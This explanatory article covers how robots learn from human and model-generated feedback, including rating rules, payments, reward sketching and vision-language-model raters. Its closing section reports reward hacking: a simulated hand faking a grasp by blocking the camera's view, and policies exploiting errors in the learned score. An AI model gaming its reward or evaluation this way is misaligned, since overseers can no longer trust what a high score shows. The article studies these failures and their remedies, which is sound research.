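Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, so raters can gain by exaggerating, as they can with the mean. Minimising the sum of absolute errors removes this incentive because the fit then behaves like a median. Huang and colleagues weight the absolute errors by how strongly each person's case could influence the model. They prove that the squared error is then at most d + 1 times the smallest possible, where d is the number of weights to fit. They also prove that no strategyproof rule without random choices can guarantee a lower multiple.

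When there is only one number to fit, the limit is twice the smallest possible squared error, but the actual error can be much lower. In the speed example, the squared distances from the five ideals add up to 21.2 for the mean and 22 for the median, a difference of 4 percent.

Random choices can lower the limit, but only for some raters. With ten weights, the limit falls from 11 to 1.83 if raters care about the size of the error in their own prediction, but stays at 11 if they care about the squared error.

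These guarantees don't cover a shared robot, where each person scores many clips and cares about the robot's behaviour, not the predicted score of one clip. A rater might accept a wrong prediction for a clip she has scored if it made the robot drive the way she likes.

### Paying for honest scores

Payments can make lying unprofitable even when the learner uses an average. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) scheme, each person pays for the loss her report causes the others. Suppose the scores for the three driving styles are values in euros. The best style for Ben and Carla together is medium, worth 13 to them. If Ana is honest, the robot chooses medium, so she pays nothing and gets a value of 4. If she exaggerates and gets slow, Ben and Carla receive only 8, so she pays 5. Slow is worth 8 to her, which leaves her with 3 instead of the 4 she would get by being honest.

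This payment scheme works if people can put a monetary value on each outcome, can afford to pay and don't collude. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. A family would probably not accept a household robot that charges them after each disagreement.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) uses future influence as an alternative reward. The platform weights each worker's feedback and adjusts the weights over time, so that workers gain more influence or pay by being honest than by lying. It is a theoretical design for language models. A robot designer who copied it would need to find out later which workers had been right, for example by checking whether a parcel arrived undamaged. This is possible for some tasks but not for matters of taste.

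Checks with known answers need the same kind of fact. The designer mixes in clips with an undisputed score, such as a correct button press or a fall, and pays a bonus to people who score them correctly. Liu and colleagues analyse such bonuses for people who rate language-model answers when the employer can't see how much effort they make. Using four times as many checks reduces the employer's loss from not seeing that effort by about three quarters if the bonus is proportional to measured quality, but by only a little more than half if it is a fixed sum for passing a threshold.

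But these contracts are designed for raters whose bad answers come from a lack of effort. A strategic rater can score the obvious clips honestly, collect the bonus and distort her scores for the debatable ones. Showing her the same clip twice doesn't help either, because she can lie the same way both times.

Peer prediction compares each rater's answers with other raters' answers instead of with known ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reviews it among the methods for feedback that has no ground truth. The simplest form, output agreement, pays two raters when they give the same answer. The raters can earn the full amount without watching any clips if they agree to call every clip good.

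A version by Dasgupta and Ghosh prevents this by subtracting how often the raters' verdicts match on different clips. Suppose half of the clips are good, and two raters each judge 80 percent of them correctly. Their verdicts match 68 percent of the time on the same clip and 50 percent of the time on different clips, so each rater earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per clip on average. If both always say "good", both rates are 100 percent and they earn nothing.

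The Bayesian truth serum also asks people to predict how others will answer, and pays more for answers that are more common than predicted. If 30 percent of raters call a movement frightening but people had predicted only 15 percent would, those who gave that answer receive a bonus. This encourages people to admit to opinions they think are unpopular. The method assumes that there are many raters, that they start from similar beliefs about the population, and that each takes her own opinion as a sign of what others think.

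Checks and peer prediction are also weak when raters have a stake in the result. If a faster robot saves Ana an hour every week, a few cents per honest score won't persuade her to score honestly. Payments for agreement could also discourage an honest person with unusual tastes from reporting them.

### Careless, strategic and hostile raters

A remedy that works against one kind of bad feedback can fail against another, because its success depends on what the rater is trying to do.

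| Rater | Aim | Typical feedback | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | To finish quickly | Random, often contradictory | More raters, repeated clips, effort bonuses |
| Strategic | To get the behaviour she wants | Consistent but exaggerated | Rules or payments that make lying unprofitable |
| Hostile | To damage the robot's behaviour | Whatever does the most harm | Limits on each person's influence and number of accounts |

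Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as someone who flips a coin for some of her answers. Such errors have no consistent direction, so they partly cancel out. Software can also find many of them because they don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa et al. (2025) detected likely labelling errors in a widely used set of language-model comparisons. Removing these labels significantly improved the models trained on the rest.

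A strategic rater's answers are harder to filter out because they look like those of an honest person with strong preferences. Robust statistics, which limit the effect of extreme values, may not protect the robot from her. For example, a trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. For the five honest speeds, it gives (4 + 5 + 6)/3 = 5. If the person who wants 6 reports 9, the rule drops one of the two 9s and keeps the other, so the result is (4 + 5 + 9)/3 = 6, the speed she wanted. A report of 100 would have the same effect, because the rule would drop it and keep the other person's honest 9.

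The median resists her, and it also resists groups. If the people who want 6 and 9 both report 10, it stays at 5.

Someone who wants the robot to fail doesn't care whether honesty would give her a better speed, so research on corrupted feedback assumes nothing about an attacker's preferences. It assumes instead that she controls only a limited share of the data. If most reports are honest, the median lies within the range of the honest reports, but that range can be wide. If an attacker adds four false accounts to the five users' accounts and reports 10 from each, the median rises from 5 to 9. With six false accounts it reaches 10, which is faster than any of the five users wanted. A designer who lets anyone rate the robot therefore has to limit how many accounts one person can open.

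## How well do scores work on physical robots, and can models do the scoring?

In most experiments with physical robots, the raters are a few people who want the robot to succeed. In 2013, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to teach a wheeled humanoid robot several simple behaviours without changing the algorithm. Daniel and colleagues' robot hand and the TurtleBot trained with COACH needed little feedback, but experts trained both, one short skill at a time.

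A robot that learns longer tasks from raw camera images needs many more judgements. Researchers have tried to get them by helping people score faster and training models to score instead.

### Drawing a score over a video

In reward sketching, a person moves through a recorded video of a robot and draws a curve underneath it. The curve's height, from 0 to 1, shows how close the robot is to its goal at each moment. A curve in the green band at the top means the task is done. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, report that one person can label hundreds of video frames a minute this way.

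They found that people agreed well on which moments of a video were better but drew their curves on different scales. They therefore didn't train the reward model to reproduce the curves. Instead, training penalises the model for breaking two rules:

- If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at one moment than at another in the same video, the predicted reward should be at least 0.1 higher.
- If the curve is above 0.85, the moment counts as a success and its predicted reward should be at least 0.9. If the curve is below 0.85, the predicted reward should be at most 0.7.

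Suppose a person draws a score of 0.5 where the gripper touches a block and 0.8 where it holds the block in the air, but the model predicts 0.60 and 0.55. The prediction for the lift should be at least 0.10 above the one for the touch, or 0.70, so the penalty is 0.15. Training then raises the prediction for the lift and lowers the one for the touch. The rule about success keeps "done" separate from "not done", which ranking alone would not do.

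The finished model then scores every moment in an archive of old recordings, including some from other tasks and some from a program that moved the arm at random. A batch reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from stored data without moving the robot, trains a policy on the scored recordings. The robot runs the policy, the new recordings go into the archive, and people sketch scores for some of them for the next round.

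For each task, people sketched only about 2 to 3 percent of the recordings. The table shows how often the arm then succeeded.

| Task | Sketched recordings | Familiar objects | Harder objects and positions | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a green object | 894 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Stack it on a red one | 1,201 | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Each rate comes from ten starting positions, so one success changes it by 10 percentage points. In a third task, the arm lifted a cloth in 74 percent of 50 trials after people had sketched 585 recordings.

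Training on the whole archive mattered as much as the sketches. When Cabi and colleagues kept the same reward model but trained policies only on recordings of the task itself, the arm failed in nearly every trial.

They also trained a reward model and a policy together on the real robot, whose task was to plug a USB stick into a computer. People sketched rewards for 100 demonstrations at the start and for about 65 more recordings during training. Across three repetitions, the average success rate passed 80 percent within eight hours.

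Sketching works only if people can judge how much progress the robot has made on a task. Cabi and colleagues note that it would be hard to use for walking, which repeats the same cycle, or for tasks where the right speed varies.

### What people tell a robot after imitation

Many current robot policies start from a large network trained to imitate demonstrations. These policies often fail at new tasks, so engineers improve them with feedback, which is more often a success label, a correction or a comparison than a score.

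Success labels require the least from a person. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how π\*0.6, a 2025 policy from the company Physical Intelligence, uses them. A model trained on past runs predicts how well the current run will end and how long it will take, and the policy learns which actions improved that prediction.

In Torne and colleagues' version of this method, the robot loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a failed run. If the predicted total rises from −60 to −50 after a movement, that movement has an advantage of 10. The method therefore turns one label for a whole run into a judgement of every movement in it. Because the robot loses a point at every step, it can't gain points by repeating a loop of movements, and the penalty for failure discourages crashing.

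Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, measured how much a person's success labels could improve a real robot arm's performance. The arm had learned by imitation and then practised two new tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. After each attempt, a person gave a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Practice lasted 6,000 steps per task, with at most 70 per attempt, so the person gave at least 86 labels for each task. Success rose from 5 to 75 percent with the monkey and from 10 to 90 percent with the drawer, measured over 20 trials each.

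A correction gives more information, because the person shows both what the robot should do instead and when its behaviour became unacceptable. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn both into comparisons. They treat the corrected movement as better than the one the robot had planned. They also treat earlier moments before the correction as better than later ones, assuming that the robot's behaviour was getting worse until the person stepped in. Another version assumes that the behaviour first improved and then got worse.

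In a study of 876 corrections from 120 people, comparisons with the planned movement were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, while comparisons based on timing predicted corrections well. Combining the two kinds did well on both tests. The study shows that corrections contain this information, but because it trained no robot policy, it doesn't show how much a robot would gain from it.

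People still score robots, but often to evaluate finished policies. In RoboArena, a project that tests policies at several sites, human evaluators score each run's progress from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues later used these scores to train a model that rates robots.

### When one overall judgement hides the reason

Torne and colleagues argue that people often can't say clearly which of two long runs is better overall. In one of their tasks, a robot arm has to move toast from a tray to a plate. In one run it might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. Two attentive people could choose differently, and the robot couldn't learn the reason from either choice. An overall score has the same weakness, since a 4 could reflect either the hygiene or the drop.

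In freeform preference learning, people instead compare the two runs on several criteria, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. In some tasks they choose the criteria themselves and describe them in their own words.

1. A reward model receives the video and the name of a criterion, and predicts a score for that criterion. It learns from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model. Because the criteria are text, it can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same thing.
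2. The model scores every recorded run on a chosen set of criteria. The algorithm rescales the scores so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average.
3. The policy learns to imitate all the runs, good and bad, with these scores added to its instructions, for example "speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1".
4. When the robot is put to work, its user asks for high scores on the criteria that matter.

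The researchers tested this on four tasks with a real robot arm, running 20 trials per method. One alternative method used a single overall comparison for each pair of runs, with extra pairs to make up for getting only one label from each. Another imitated the original demonstrations plus successful runs.

| Task | Freeform preferences | One overall comparison | Imitation with added successes |
|---|---|---|---|
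| Set a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plate toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube into a requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The bowl task favours the new method because it tests whether a user can change the robot's goal after training. Without that task, the new method still has a large advantage, averaging 73 percent against 39 and 40 percent for the other two. For the shorts, the overall comparisons had fewer labels because matching the number would have been too expensive.

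Asking about several criteria also saved time, because people had to watch each pair of videos only once to answer several questions. For the toast, 295 pairs produced 1,477 judgements under 41 criterion names, and each judgement took a little over half as long as an overall comparison.

As the robot learned to fold shorts, people changed what they judged, first checking whether each fold happened at all and later looking at wrinkles and alignment. Scoring each named criterion separately lets the learning algorithm distinguish this change from a rater becoming stricter, which it couldn't do with a single overall score.

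Torne and colleagues collected only comparisons, so they did not test whether separate scores for each criterion would work as well.

### Reading a score from brain signals

People may not have to give a judgement deliberately. When they notice an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used a neural network to estimate the probability of this response from two-second recordings and turned it into a reward:

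reward = 1 − P(error response)

If the network estimates a 30 percent chance of an error response, the robot gets a reward of 0.7. This reward is never negative, so on its own it could create positive circuits, loops of behavior that the robot can repeat to collect reward without finishing the task. The researchers combined it with task rewards for events such as success and collisions.

In a simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. Late in training, it succeeded in 39 percent of trials with the brain signals, 54 percent with a detailed hand-written reward, and none with a reward based only on success and collisions. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 39 points for the brain signals and 45 for the detailed reward.

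The brain signals came from recordings of 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment. For most of these people, the network classified the signals correctly 70 to 90 percent of the time. The result suggests that a robot can learn despite classification errors. But nobody watched the simulated arm, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's brains would respond to an arm that passes too close to a bottle.

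### How a model becomes a rater

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses one to rate robots without training it further. The method, ERL-VLM, first has the model describe what an image shows about the task, then gives the description back and asks for a rating such as "bad", "average" or "good". ERL-VLM uses these ratings to train a smaller reward model with the rating-class method of White and colleagues.

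The researchers changed that method in two ways. Because nearly every rating early in training is "bad", they made sure that each batch of training data contains every class. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss, which is very sensitive to wrong labels, with the sum of the absolute errors over all classes. If the reward model gives the labelled class a probability of 1 percent, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6, and at 0.01 percent it is 9.2. The new loss is 1.98 in the first case and just under 2 in the second, so a single mistaken rating can't dominate training.

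Ratings usually worked better than comparisons when Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) answered the same number of questions for each. ERL-VLM did best among methods that used vision-language models in six of seven kinds of simulated task. Given 50 demonstrations of opening a drawer, a real robot arm succeeded 60 percent of the time with ERL-VLM, 37 percent with a reward given only at the end of each demonstration, and 23 percent with imitation.

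Lee and colleagues instead trained a model, RoboReward, specifically to rate whole attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They chose five levels after a simulation in which models learned to predict either success or progress. Robots learned much more slowly from predicted success than from predicted progress, and five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale. The models were trained on error-free labels from the simulator, so the experiment shows that graded scores help when models do the rating but doesn't test whether they help when inconsistent people do it.

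A model that scores robot videos needs examples of failure, but most robot recordings show successes. Lee and colleagues created failures by changing the instructions paired with the videos. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot is a success for that task, a partial success for "place the pepper on the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot". They also cut videos off before the end. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on a five-point scale.

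*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict progress at every moment. It assumes that progress rises steadily during a successful demonstration, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. That assumption doesn't suit failed runs, so the model learns from them by comparison, with a successful run of the same task ranked above a failed one. The training data also includes videos that run backwards for a while, labelled with falling progress, and videos paired with the wrong instruction, labelled with zero progress throughout. The full dataset has more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot.

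Training on comparisons and failed runs made the model much better at ordering failed, partly successful and successful runs. Liang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It was 0.31 for a model trained only on progress, 0.54 when comparisons were added and 0.64 when failed runs were added as well. All three versions predicted steadily rising progress in successful videos almost equally well, so a test on successful runs alone would not have shown the difference.

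### How well do models agree with people?

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 videos. The larger version of RoboReward did best, with an average error of 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.85, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics, had 0.91. The test doesn't cover the generations of models released after December 2025.

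These figures do not measure agreement with independent human raters, because GPT-5 mini helped create and check the labels for most of the videos. A person then accepted or rejected each label after seeing the video and GPT-5 mini's explanation, which could anchor people's judgements and favour GPT-5 mini in the ranking. The RoboArena videos are a better test because people gave the original scores. On these, RoboReward was off by 0.77 points, Qwen3-VL, an ordinary open model, by 0.85, and GPT-5 mini by 0.86.

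Other tests produce different rankings. Liang and colleagues asked models to detect failures in 100 runs of a real arm. They graded the models by F1 score, which combines the share of failures a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Robometer scored 0.81, the smaller version of RoboReward 0.74 and GPT-5 mini 0.33. Each team's model came first in that team's tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

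The most useful test of a model's scores is whether a robot improves by learning from them. Lee and colleagues repeated their monkey and drawer experiments with two models in place of the person. Liang and colleagues trained a different arm on a one-stage task and a two-stage task.

| Task | Before practice | Person | RoboReward | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the monkey | 5% | 75% | 50% | 10% | – |
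| Open the drawer | 10% | 90% | 80% | 45% | – |
| One-stage task | 20% | – | 55% | – | 85% |
| Two-stage task | 20% | – | 20% | – | 70% |

With Robometer, the one-stage task took at most 45 minutes of practice, and people only had to put the objects back. Each figure comes from 20 trials. On the monkey task, human scoring and RoboReward differed by five successes, which could easily be chance (p = 0.19 by Fisher's exact test). The failure of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on the same task is much less likely to be chance.

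Dense scores may also reduce how far ahead a robot has to look as it learns, since each score can already reflect progress towards the goal. When Liang and colleagues trained another arm on stored recordings, Robometer's scores worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest of the three they tried, which gives the least weight to later rewards.

### Which human errors do models remove, copy or add?

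A model with fixed weights doesn't tire or become stricter as the robot improves, as human raters can. It scores recorded images, so its ratings need no correction for reaction time. Using one model for all the ratings also avoids having to put different raters' scores on a common scale.

A model's ratings can still be inconsistent. Luu and colleagues found that four rating classes worked worse than two or three in both tasks they tested, and they suspect the model used the extra class inconsistently. Two classes worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where success is obvious, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be half open.

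Models can copy flaws from their training data. RoboReward was trained partly on human progress scores, so it may have picked up the evaluators' habits in giving partial credit. Robometer was trained to treat progress as rising steadily in successful demonstrations, so even two seconds of hesitation by a demonstrator count as progress.

A model trained mostly on successes may also overrate failures. This resembles positivity bias, but it comes from a lack of examples of failure rather than a wish to encourage the robot, so adding failures to the training data can reduce it.

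Models sometimes make scoring errors that an attentive person would rarely make. In one run shown by Lee and colleagues, the arm never gripped the drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the run 5 out of 5. When the model was prompted to describe the video, its description correctly listed the objects on the table but also included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. In another run, the drawer opened but the model gave a 2, and its description ended just before the grasp.

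Luu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that had to compare two equally bad runs often labeled one as better. Rating each run separately avoids this problem, since both can be rated "bad".

### What happens when the robot exploits the score?

A learned score is reliable only for behaviour similar to what the raters or the model have already judged. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, so it tends to find the cases where the score is wrong.

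Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. It learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the video. They answered honestly, but the flat image didn't show depth. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to help people judge distances.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made a similar mistake about the toy monkey. It gave full marks for placing the monkey on the towel, although the arm was still holding it above the towel at the end of the video. A robot trained on this score would get no extra reward for letting go.

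In Liang and colleagues' experiments, RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object. The system counted this as a success and ended the attempt, so the robot learned to repeat the mistake. The robot trained with Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object. Both models' training included videos paired with the wrong instructions, so that alone can't explain the difference.

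The most direct remedy for a reward model's errors is to collect new scores. Cabi and colleagues found that their early policies often exploited "delusions", undesired behaviours to which the reward model gave high rewards. People then sketched rewards for some of the recordings that showed these behaviours, and the team trained a new reward model and a new policy. Each task typically took two or three rounds. In the stacking task, the first policy picked up the block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded. The archive of recordings also grew between rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new sketches alone.

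To test the need for fresh feedback more directly, Christiano and colleagues ran a version of their method that collected all comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on almost forever. Collecting feedback during training prevents this because people can see the new behaviour and rate it lower.

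Extra camera views can make a false grasp easier to spot. Cabi and colleagues recorded their robot with several cameras around the workspace and on its wrist, and their reward model also used readings from sensors in the arm. The reward model of Torne and colleagues uses both a wrist camera and an outside view. Neither paper isolates the effect of the extra information. Luu and colleagues removed the robot from the images in their simulated table-top tasks so that the model would focus on the objects. This also stops the arm from blocking the view, but it is much easier to do in a simulator than with a real camera.

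A designer can also limit how hard the robot pursues the score. Torne and colleagues train a policy to imitate recorded runs, with each run's scores as part of its instructions, rather than to search freely for the highest reward. This probably makes strange behaviour less likely, but the policy can still do things that nobody demonstrated. In a simulation, it learned to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, although the demonstrations were fast only for the left-hand peg. Torne and colleagues also argue that merging all criteria into one number makes exploitation more likely, but their experiments don't test this separately.

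None of these remedies guarantees that a high score means success, so Cabi and colleagues had a human operator judge the final trials on the real robot instead of the reward model used to train it.
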